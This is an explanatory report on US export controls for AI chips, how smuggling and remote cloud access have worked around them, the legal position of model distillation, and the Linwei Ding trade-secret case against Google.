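# Sabotage and Espionage against AI Hardware and Intellectual Property: Data-Centre Attacks, Model Distillation and Chip Smuggling

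## What is stolen, smuggled or attacked, and how anyone knows

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on specialised computer chips, the data centres that hold them, and technical knowledge that a few companies keep secret. Governments and companies compete for all three, partly by covert means, including attacking data centres, stealing chip designs and model files, smuggling chips, and training rival models on the answers of someone else's model.

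The rules that chip smugglers try to evade are mostly American. Since October 2022 the United States has applied export controls to the most powerful AI chips. These controls require a government licence before anyone sends listed technology to certain countries or buyers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Their stated aim, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is to limit China's ability to use large AI systems in developing weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. The policy is disputed in Washington. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, reports that some believe the controls push China to build its own chip industry, while others believe relaxing them would fill gaps that the industry cannot yet fill itself.

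### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does very many simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images for video games. An AI model consists of billions of learned numbers. Training the model adjusts those numbers, and running it (inference) uses them to work out an answer. Both consist essentially of multiplying and adding, trillions of times a second, and a GPU spreads that arithmetic over thousands of small units.

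Buyers seldom deal in single chips. Manufacturers install them in servers, commonly eight to a machine. Nvidia, the American company whose designs dominate the field, lists its H100 in servers of four or eight, with each chip drawing up to 700 watts. A GPU cluster joins many servers through fast links so that they can work on one model together. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the largest, the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the later H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s in June 2025. A few servers fit in a van, but a cluster of that size needs large buildings, a heavy power supply and cooling, none of which its owner can easily hide.

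Few companies can supply such machines. As of December 2025, according to Khan and colleagues, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters ran mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. Nvidia designs the chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the die. The die and memory are then joined in a step called advanced packaging. Hopper chips and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use much of the same capacity at each of these stages, so making more of one can mean making fewer of the other. The Institute for Progress, the think tank that published Khan's report, later estimated that if the supply of memory could not grow at all, every 100,000 Hopper H200s for China could delay about 75,000 Blackwell B200s.

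Khan and colleagues estimate that Chinese manufacturers cannot make up the difference soon. They put Chinese output of AI chips at 1–4% of American output in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026, provided that the United States and its allies keep and strengthen their controls on chipmaking machines. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. These figures serve Khan and colleagues' argument that exports would erode the American lead, but the shortage they describe explains why restricted chips are worth smuggling.

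### How the rules measure a chip

American rules rank chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The formula comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Makers' datasheets normally include this doubling already, so the datasheet figure need only be multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS adds up the results for all processing units, and CSET explains that the sum covers everything on the same circuit board, so that a maker cannot escape the limit by splitting one large chip into several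 small ones.

Nvidia advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for the H100. According to a note on its datasheet, this assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero, and the speed without it is half as high. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, about 989 trillion operations a second, and multiplies it by the number of bits, 16, which gives roughly 15,800. The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, does about 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives roughly 2,370. The H100's result is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800, while the H20's is about half of it.

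| Chip | Generation | TPP (approximate) | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | 5,000 | Nvidia's leading data-centre chip before the H100 |
| H100 | Hopper | 15,800 | Released in 2022; the usual unit of comparison |
| H800 | Hopper | 15,800 | H100 with slower links to other chips, for China |
| H20 | Hopper | 2,400 | H100 with far less processing power, for China |
| H200 | Hopper | 15,800 | H100 with more and faster memory, released in 2024 |
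| B300 | Blackwell | 60,000 | Flagship of the Blackwell generation |

The values for the H20 and H200 match those in MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a bank's newsletter. The A100's value follows from its published speed of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The B300's value is the least certain. Khan and colleagues give a speed of 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits for the GB200, a close relative, and treat the B300 as three times faster at 4 bits than at 8. If the two chips are equally fast at 8 bits, the B300's TPP is 5,000 × 3 × 4, or 60,000. Excluding the 4-bit mode, which few developers had used much by the end of 2025, lowers it to 40,000.

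Published comparisons also depend on which limit the writer uses. Khan and colleagues put the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the permitted performance, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the H200 at nine times. These ratios fit the limit of 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, rather than the better-known limit of 4,800.

TPP does not measure the speed of the links between chips or memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, and buyers care about both. The H800 is much worse than the H100 only in link speed. Processing power usually limits the speed of training, but memory bandwidth more often limits inference, where the H20 does much better than its TPP suggests. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and 40% more memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for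 Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) now requires a chip to fall below both a TPP limit and a memory-bandwidth limit to qualify for the milder kind of licence review.

To count different chips together, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's computing power relative to one H100. By total processing performance (TPP), a thousand H20s equal about 150 H100-equivalents. That figure understates how useful H20s are to a buyer who wants to run models rather than train them.

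### What an owner can lose

A chip is a physical object, so stealing it deprives the owner of it, smuggling it requires someone to transport it, and an attacker can destroy it. But people in another country can also use a chip's computing power remotely. CSET noted in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent time on restricted chips from cloud providers, including American ones.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a finished model, are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and the owner may never notice. The thief can then run the model without its developer's consent or safeguards, but still needs chips to do so. A January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security placed the weights of certain advanced models under controls separate from those on chips, but the Trump administration later rescinded it. Trade secrets such as chip layouts,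 training methods and internal software are as easy to copy as weights, but they are worth little to a thief without engineers who can use them.

Someone can also copy a model's abilities from its answers, without taking the weights from the developer's computers. Developers sell access through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests and receive replies. With enough requests and replies, a customer can train a second model to imitate the first. This is called distillation, and the original model is the teacher and the imitator is the student. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher's terms of use, and companies that complain of it call it a "distillation attack". Because the student has its own weights, an investigator cannot confirm distillation by comparing the two models'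 files, as they could if the weights had been stolen.

### Sabotage, espionage, smuggling, avoidance and breach of terms

Sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption. Someone who cuts a data centre's power to stop a training run commits sabotage even though they take nothing. Espionage is secretly taking information for a government or a competitor, for example when an engineer copies chip designs from an employer's network and gives them to a company abroad.

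Chips are usually smuggled by diversion, in which a dealer buys servers for a permitted customer or country and then illegally sends them on to a forbidden one. Khan and colleagues point to US criminal prosecutions over attempts to get H100s and H200s into China. Buyers can also conceal their identity from the manufacturer. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls.

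Lawful avoidance means staying just inside the rules. The October 2022 controls applied only to chips that had both fast processing and fast links to other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. They kept their processing performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*. When BIS extended the controls to these chips a year later, Nvidia cut the processing power instead and offered the H20. CSET describes the A800 and H800 as legally developed and says BIS thought them nearly as good for training AI models as the chips it had already banned. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, so the use of Nvidia hardware to train a Chinese model does not prove smuggling.

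A company that breaches terms of use breaks a private contract. For example, it might open an API account, accept a clause that forbids training competing models on the answers, and then train one anyway. This may or may not also break the law.

Whether a chip sale is lawful depends on the date and the buyer. A dealer could ship H800s to Beijing without a licence in the spring of 2023 but needed one a year later. Under the 2023 rules, CSET expected officials to refuse H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of China's Alibaba but allow them to a Saudi subsidiary of France's OVHcloud. A report that restricted chips arrived somewhere is therefore incomplete without the date, the buyer and the buyer's parent company.

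### The kinds of evidence

People who smuggle chips or steal secrets try to leave no record, and most of those who publicly describe what they do have a stake in the matter. Prosecutors want convictions, AI companies want protection from competitors, Nvidia wants to sell chips, and many think tanks want the rules tightened or loosened. Their evidence is still useful, but its weaknesses differ from source to source.

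Court records are the most detailed source. An indictment names people, dates, companies and shipments, and often quotes private messages. But it is only an accusation, which a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution and before anyone has cross-examined a witness. A guilty plea or a conviction is much stronger evidence, although a plea covers only the conduct that both sides agreed to include. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cadence, an American company that sells chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 and paid about $213 million to resolve criminal and civil charges over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. Court records also cover only people who were caught, so they show how some smugglers worked but not how many others succeeded.

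Journalists, congressional staff and expert witnesses also describe cases that no prosecutor has brought, often relying on anonymous sources. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee, for example, cites "government sources" when discussing the H800. Such sources may be well placed, but a reader cannot tell whether they saw a document or heard a rumour, or whether two news stories that seem to confirm each other rely on the same official.

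Estimates can address scale, which court cases cannot, but they are only as good as their assumptions. Khan and colleagues calculate that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI computing power in 2026 as China. The range comes entirely from whether they count Blackwell chips at their 8-bit or 4-bit speed. In the scenarios with legal H200 sales, they assume that China also smuggles some Blackwells, so the results are not evidence of how much smuggling takes place.

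Companies that accuse others of distilling their models rely on their own records of accounts, payments and requests. Outsiders cannot examine these records, partly because publishing them would expose customers and show future offenders what to avoid. This makes the accusations harder to check than a public performance claim. For example, Nvidia has advertised Blackwell systems as 30 times faster than the H200 at inference, and Khan and colleagues found that the figure compared the best case for the new chip with the worst case for the old one. The hardest step in distillation cases is attribution, which means identifying the person, company or state behind the observed activity. A burst of suspicious requests may be real and its author still unknown, particularly when the requests came through a reseller that hides its customers. Reports of physical attacks have a similar difficulty, because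 a photograph of a burnt-out server hall seldom shows whether the cause was a fault, a criminal or a government.

Experiments are the only evidence that others can repeat. Researchers can distil a model themselves and measure what the student model learns, or test whether a defence stops them. They choose the teacher (the model being copied), the student and the amount of data, usually on a smaller scale than a commercial developer would, and they know which model copied which. A company secretly distilling a rival's model can mix the answers with other data, spread its requests over many accounts and change its methods when the rival reacts. Experiments therefore show what is possible under stated conditions, but not whether any particular company did it.

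## What the law forbids: chips, cloud access and model outputs

BIS runs a detailed licensing system for AI chips, and its rules have changed almost every year since 2022. Until November 2026, BIS largely did not regulate the renting of those chips abroad. No American statute deals specifically with distillation, so a developer who objects to it has to rely on laws written for other purposes.

### The 2022 limits and the chips that passed them

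The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first rule on AI chips on 7 October 2022, and the part covering the chips took effect on 21 October. A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had processing power of 4,800 or more on the measure that BIS later replaced with TPP. BIS applied a "presumption of denial" to most applications, meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise.

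Nvidia's A100 only just reached both limits, with a processing performance of 4,992 and links that carry 600 gigabytes per second. For the A800, Nvidia cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second, which avoided the licence requirement. It also slowed the H100's links from 900 gigabytes per second. The resulting H800 kept the H100's full processing power but needed no licence for China.

The licence requirement also depended far more on where the chips were going than on who owned the buyer. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy H100s without a licence. The main exceptions were chips for a Chinese supercomputer and buyers on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that American suppliers may not freely sell to. BIS tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations on that list in the same rule.

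### The 2023 limits and the H20

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test. Its second rule, published on 25 October 2023 and effective from 17 November, ranks chips by TPP and by performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the density test counters buyers who would otherwise combine many small chips to match one restricted chip. Nvidia told investors that the government had ordered it to apply the new requirements earlier, from 23 October.

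| TPP | Performance density | Sale of a data-centre chip to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS, which has 25 days to object |
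| Below all of these | Below all of these | No licence or notice needed under these limits |

The H20 falls just inside the last row. Its exact TPP is 2,368, and notification could begin at 2,400. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9, below the other notification limit of 3.2. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without telling BIS, and could give it fast memory because none of the limits covered memory bandwidth.

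BIS also exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, exceeded that limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the 4090D, that stayed below it.

In 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to several dozen countries besides China, mainly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China, but officials would normally approve those applications. The 2023 rule also stopped Chinese companies from avoiding the requirement by buying through foreign subsidiaries. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in any other country under a US arms embargo, now needed a licence for these chips wherever in the world it was. But a locally owned company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil could still buy H100s without a licence. The sale was illegal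 only if the seller knew that the chips were really for a Chinese company or would travel on to China. Smugglers later used false paperwork to get around this restriction.

Chinese companies could also lawfully buy goods before new restrictions on them took effect. When some businesses asked BIS for longer notice of new rules, it replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and parts.

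### The diffusion rule and the gap it left

On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a far broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, with easier terms for close allies. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a customer could have received chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, an amount the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs.

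After protests from industry and allied governments, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally remove it until November 2026, so its requirements stayed in the published regulations for eighteen months after the announcement.

The diffusion rule had moved part of the 2023 headquarters requirement to a different section of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. Once BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, sellers to Chinese subsidiaries could argue that this requirement had lapsed too. BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed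 that companies with headquarters in China need a licence even for deliveries outside China.

The South China Morning Post reported that top American chips may have been reaching Chinese subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia for almost a year. One anonymous industry source put the number of chips in the hundreds of thousands. Even if that estimate is right, the sellers were not necessarily smugglers, because some may have believed the sales were legal.

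### Selling the H20 and H200

BIS can also restrict a product by writing privately to its maker. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link speed. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. No published limit had changed, and earlier H20 sales remained legal.

In July 2025 Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences after all. In August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales to China. The arrangement had a weak legal basis. The US Constitution bars taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the chip rules, bars fees for processing licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published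 any regulation to implement the payment.

Trump announced in December 2025 that he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200, this time for a 25% share. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the change in a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. Officials now review applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case, without presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is below both limits, at roughly 15,800 and 4,800. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

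The conditions are strict. An applicant must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for chips and that factories will not divert capacity from equally or more advanced ones, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. For each product, the combined TPP shipped to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds that an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and that sellers must check who their customers are and who could use the chips remotely.

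The testing requirement brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States before they go to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time. The government can therefore collect its 25% as an import tax, which the Constitution allows.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to the sales. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China, much as it can already review large arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, but committee approval does not make it law. An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American buyers first. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025, although the H200 conditions on American supply resemble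 it.

### China's restrictions on buying

Even when the United States allowed a chip to be sold to China, Chinese companies could not always buy it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, including a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. In November Reuters reported that the Chinese government had instructed new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

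Reuters also reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had instructions not to let H200s in and, two weeks later, that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. Most of these orders became public through anonymous sources, and Chinese officials published few as formal rules. Beijing seems to have wanted to protect demand for chips from Huawei and other domestic makers while letting the largest AI developers have some of the American chips they wanted. A Chinese buyer that obtained H200s in this period might therefore have broken Chinese instructions, American law, both or neither.

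### Renting chips abroad

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. A company in Shanghai that rents time on H100s in Malaysia receives none of these. It sends data and programs to the data centre and gets back results, while the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS followed this reasoning in advice that lawyers have cited for years. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its conclusion that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations. A provider could still break the law, for example by knowingly helping a customer to develop weapons of mass destruction.

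The data-centre owner still had to obtain the chips legally. Under the 2023 rule, a Chinese cloud company needed a licence to do this in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company did not, and it could then rent the chips to Chinese customers. Companies in Southeast Asia built data centres to serve this demand.

BIS and its critics now disagree about whether all of these rentals were legal. BIS said in November 2026 that the 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. BIS also urged companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable.

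Both sides can cite the text of the 2023 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to stop Chinese companies from training models by "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries", but its example was a Chinese cloud provider that owns the servers. It also asked the public what further regulations might be needed for customers who rent computing power to develop large models, which suggests that it did not think it had already dealt with such rentals. A prosecutor would probably find it hard to convict a provider for renting out computing power before November 2026 if the rental involved no false statements.

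The Remote Access Security Act would settle BIS's future authority over remote access by adding it to the activities the agency may control. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026, and BIS had argued for it, but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts whether BIS has the power to impose all of its new rule without the Act. A data-centre company challenging the rule in court could cite BIS's support for the bill as evidence that the agency lacked that power.

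### The November 2026 rule

BIS (2026) announced its rule on remote access on 15 November 2026 and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. BIS filed the text for public inspection the next day, which is why many news reports give 16 November. The rule took effect on 19 November.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries with a higher than normal risk of diversion. Under the rule, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian telephone company could not. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The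 Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except in transactions that involve only certain approved organisations.

The other main part concerns who uses the chips. A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review calculates that this equals about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. The limit is less than half the annual amount that the diffusion rule would have allowed a customer without a licence. BIS adds up computing power across data centres that are networked to work together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work over several buildings.

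An operator that starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after receiving the chips also needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Operators already doing so had 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, the seller must presume that something is wrong.

The limit on Chinese customers also applies to American-owned data centres, so US companies cannot use sites in Singapore to rent unlimited computing power to Chinese companies. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* describes US companies as exempt, but the exemption covers only the requirement for the five countries.

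Several kinds of access remain legal without a licence. Data centres may rent smaller amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and may provide any amount for systems that only rank or recommend products, services or content, as long as the seller reports the arrangement. A locally owned company in a country such as Japan can still buy chips if it does not serve Chinese customers above the limit. As worded, the rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. A Chinese company that lost access to a thousand H100s in Malaysia could therefore rent the same number in Texas without breaking this rule.

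### From chips to models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two models from Anthropic, an American AI company. Earlier controls had centred on computing hardware, and this extended them to particular finished models. The diffusion rule's more general control on model weights never came into use, and BIS removed it in November, according to Holland & Knight.

Weights are legally simpler to control than distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs. A file of weights resembles the software and technology that export rules already cover. But someone distilling a model may train the new one entirely in China, so that only ordinary questions and answers cross the border.

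### Why existing law fits distillation badly

Contract law gives the most direct claim, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI or Anthropic can close a customer's account immediately. Recovering damages is harder, because they have to identify the customer, show how much business they lost to the copying and collect from a company that may have no assets in the United States. A company that got the outputs from a reseller, or from a dataset that someone else published, may never have accepted the terms.

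American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a contract that would act as a private copyright. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge dismissed X's claims against Bright Data for collecting public posts, partly because the claims conflicted with the balance Congress had struck in copyright law. Answers from a paid API are less public than those posts, so a court might rule differently on them.

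A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author, so most unedited model answers are unprotected. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it has in an answer to the customer. Even where copyright applies, it covers the wording of a text but not the method behind it, and a distiller mainly wants the teacher model's skill at mathematics or programming.

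A developer that sued would also have to avoid undermining its own defence in other cases. In June 2025 Anthropic persuaded a federal judge that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner. A distiller could make a similar argument about answers it had paid for. But earlier that year another judge rejected the defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, where a start-up had used a competitor's summaries of court decisions to build a rival legal search tool. Human editors had written those summaries, however, so copyright protected them.

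Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights and unpublished training methods qualify easily, but answers sold to millions of customers do not. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it, and a distiller can argue that this is what it did.

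The developer's best reply comes from *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which an appeals court held that scraping a huge number of insurance quotes could count as misappropriation of the database behind them, even though each quote was public. The argument is even stronger for hidden reasoning traces, the working a model generates before its answer, if someone extracts them by trickery.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or go into parts of it that are closed to them. A paying API customer has permission to send requests, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person who may access information does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. But in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that a company broke the law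 by continuing to access Facebook's computers after receiving a letter telling it to stop. By analogy, a distiller that keeps opening accounts under false names after a ban runs a greater risk. Paying with stolen cards is fraud whatever the distiller does with the answers.

None of these decisions concerned a language model trained on another model's answers. But they suggest that a developer's case depends much more on how the distiller got access, for example by using false identities, than on the training that followed.

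### The April 2026 memo and the sanctions bill

In a memo to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The memo created no new legal prohibitions, but Kratsios said that the government would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold those responsible to account.

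New penalties would require either an act of Congress or the use of existing powers. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, already lets the president sanction foreigners for significant theft of trade secrets, but distillation may not count as such theft. The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026, would avoid that problem. The government would identify foreign organisations that extract important technical features from closed American models, and could then sanction them.

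Sanctions would be more practical than a lawsuit because the government can cut a company off from American suppliers and banks without first winning a trial or finding assets to seize. But officials can act on evidence that the accused company never sees, and a mistaken attribution would be difficult to correct. Congress would also have to define the offence narrowly enough to exclude ordinary customers and researchers, who also study models by collecting large numbers of answers.

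### Do chip controls help or backfire?

Supporters of the controls point to China's shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. More chips would let Chinese developers train larger models, run more experiments and serve more customers, including the Chinese armed forces. Sales to China may also take scarce memory and factory capacity away from American buyers.

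Opponents reply that the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended H20 sales that July, saying that Chinese programmers would come to depend on American technology. Most AI developers write their programs with Nvidia's software and would need time to switch to another maker's chips. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument, but others have made it too. Companies that commented on the 2022 rule warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that foreign manufacturers might remove American parts from their products to avoid the rules. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that disadvantage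 American companies.

Both sides of the debate over chip controls cite DeepSeek, which reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had been free to sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so V3 is better evidence of a badly drawn limit than of what happens when China cannot get such chips. Opponents of the controls take it as proof that Chinese engineers can manage with restricted hardware.

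Much of the disagreement is about what limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei can sell every chip it can make, and a shortage of chipmaking machines and memory prevents it from making more, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. Khan and colleagues' estimate that Chinese output is only a few per cent of American output supports this view for 2025 and 2026. If Huawei's output grows until it has to compete for customers, American sales could reduce its income and slow its progress, which would strengthen Lutnick's argument.

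China's own restrictions on buying American chips complicate the arguments both for and against export controls. They suggest that Beijing wants an independent chip industry whether or not Washington allows exports, which weakens the claim that American controls are why it wants one and that lifting them would make China dependent again. But they also suggest that officials in Beijing doubted Huawei could sell everything it made if the H20 were available, since otherwise they would have had little reason to discourage purchases of it.

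## Court records on theft: chip designs and AI secrets taken by insiders

US federal prosecutors can bring two charges under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 against someone who steals AI secrets. For both, they must prove that the information was a trade secret, meaning that it was valuable because competitors did not know it and that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it.

The usual charge is theft of trade secrets, with a maximum of 10 years in prison per count. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took the secret, meant it to benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years. For that charge, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one. They need not prove intended harm to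 the owner.

A federal judge held that the foreign government need not have ordered the theft or even known about it, Courthouse News reported. But a thief who dealt directly with the state is much easier to convict of espionage than one who hopes to start a private company in China. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) describes the case of Walter Liew, a California businessman who sold secrets of the chemical company DuPont to Chinese state-owned companies. An appeals court upheld his convictions.

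### Linwei Ding and Google's AI chips

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he took secrets about Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and about its GPU systems. The files also covered the software that coordinates the chips and the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together, they resembled a set of instructions for building and running a cluster. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

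The Wire China, which followed the trial, reports that he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he transferred 1,255 documents this way, about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of them, about 2,400 pages, contained trade secrets.

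Ding was looking for work in China during the same period. A Beijing start-up, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer in June 2022, a few weeks after his first uploads. He left Rongshu the next spring and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still employed at Google. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of AI chips.

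Ding's lawyers said he had kept personal notes to remember his work. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports their argument that many of the documents were not really secret, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open them. They also said he never used, transferred or sold the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone, and a defence expert testified that nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system from them. None of this is a complete defence to theft, because the crime is taking the secrets with the required intent. In January 2026 the jury took about three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.

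On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports.

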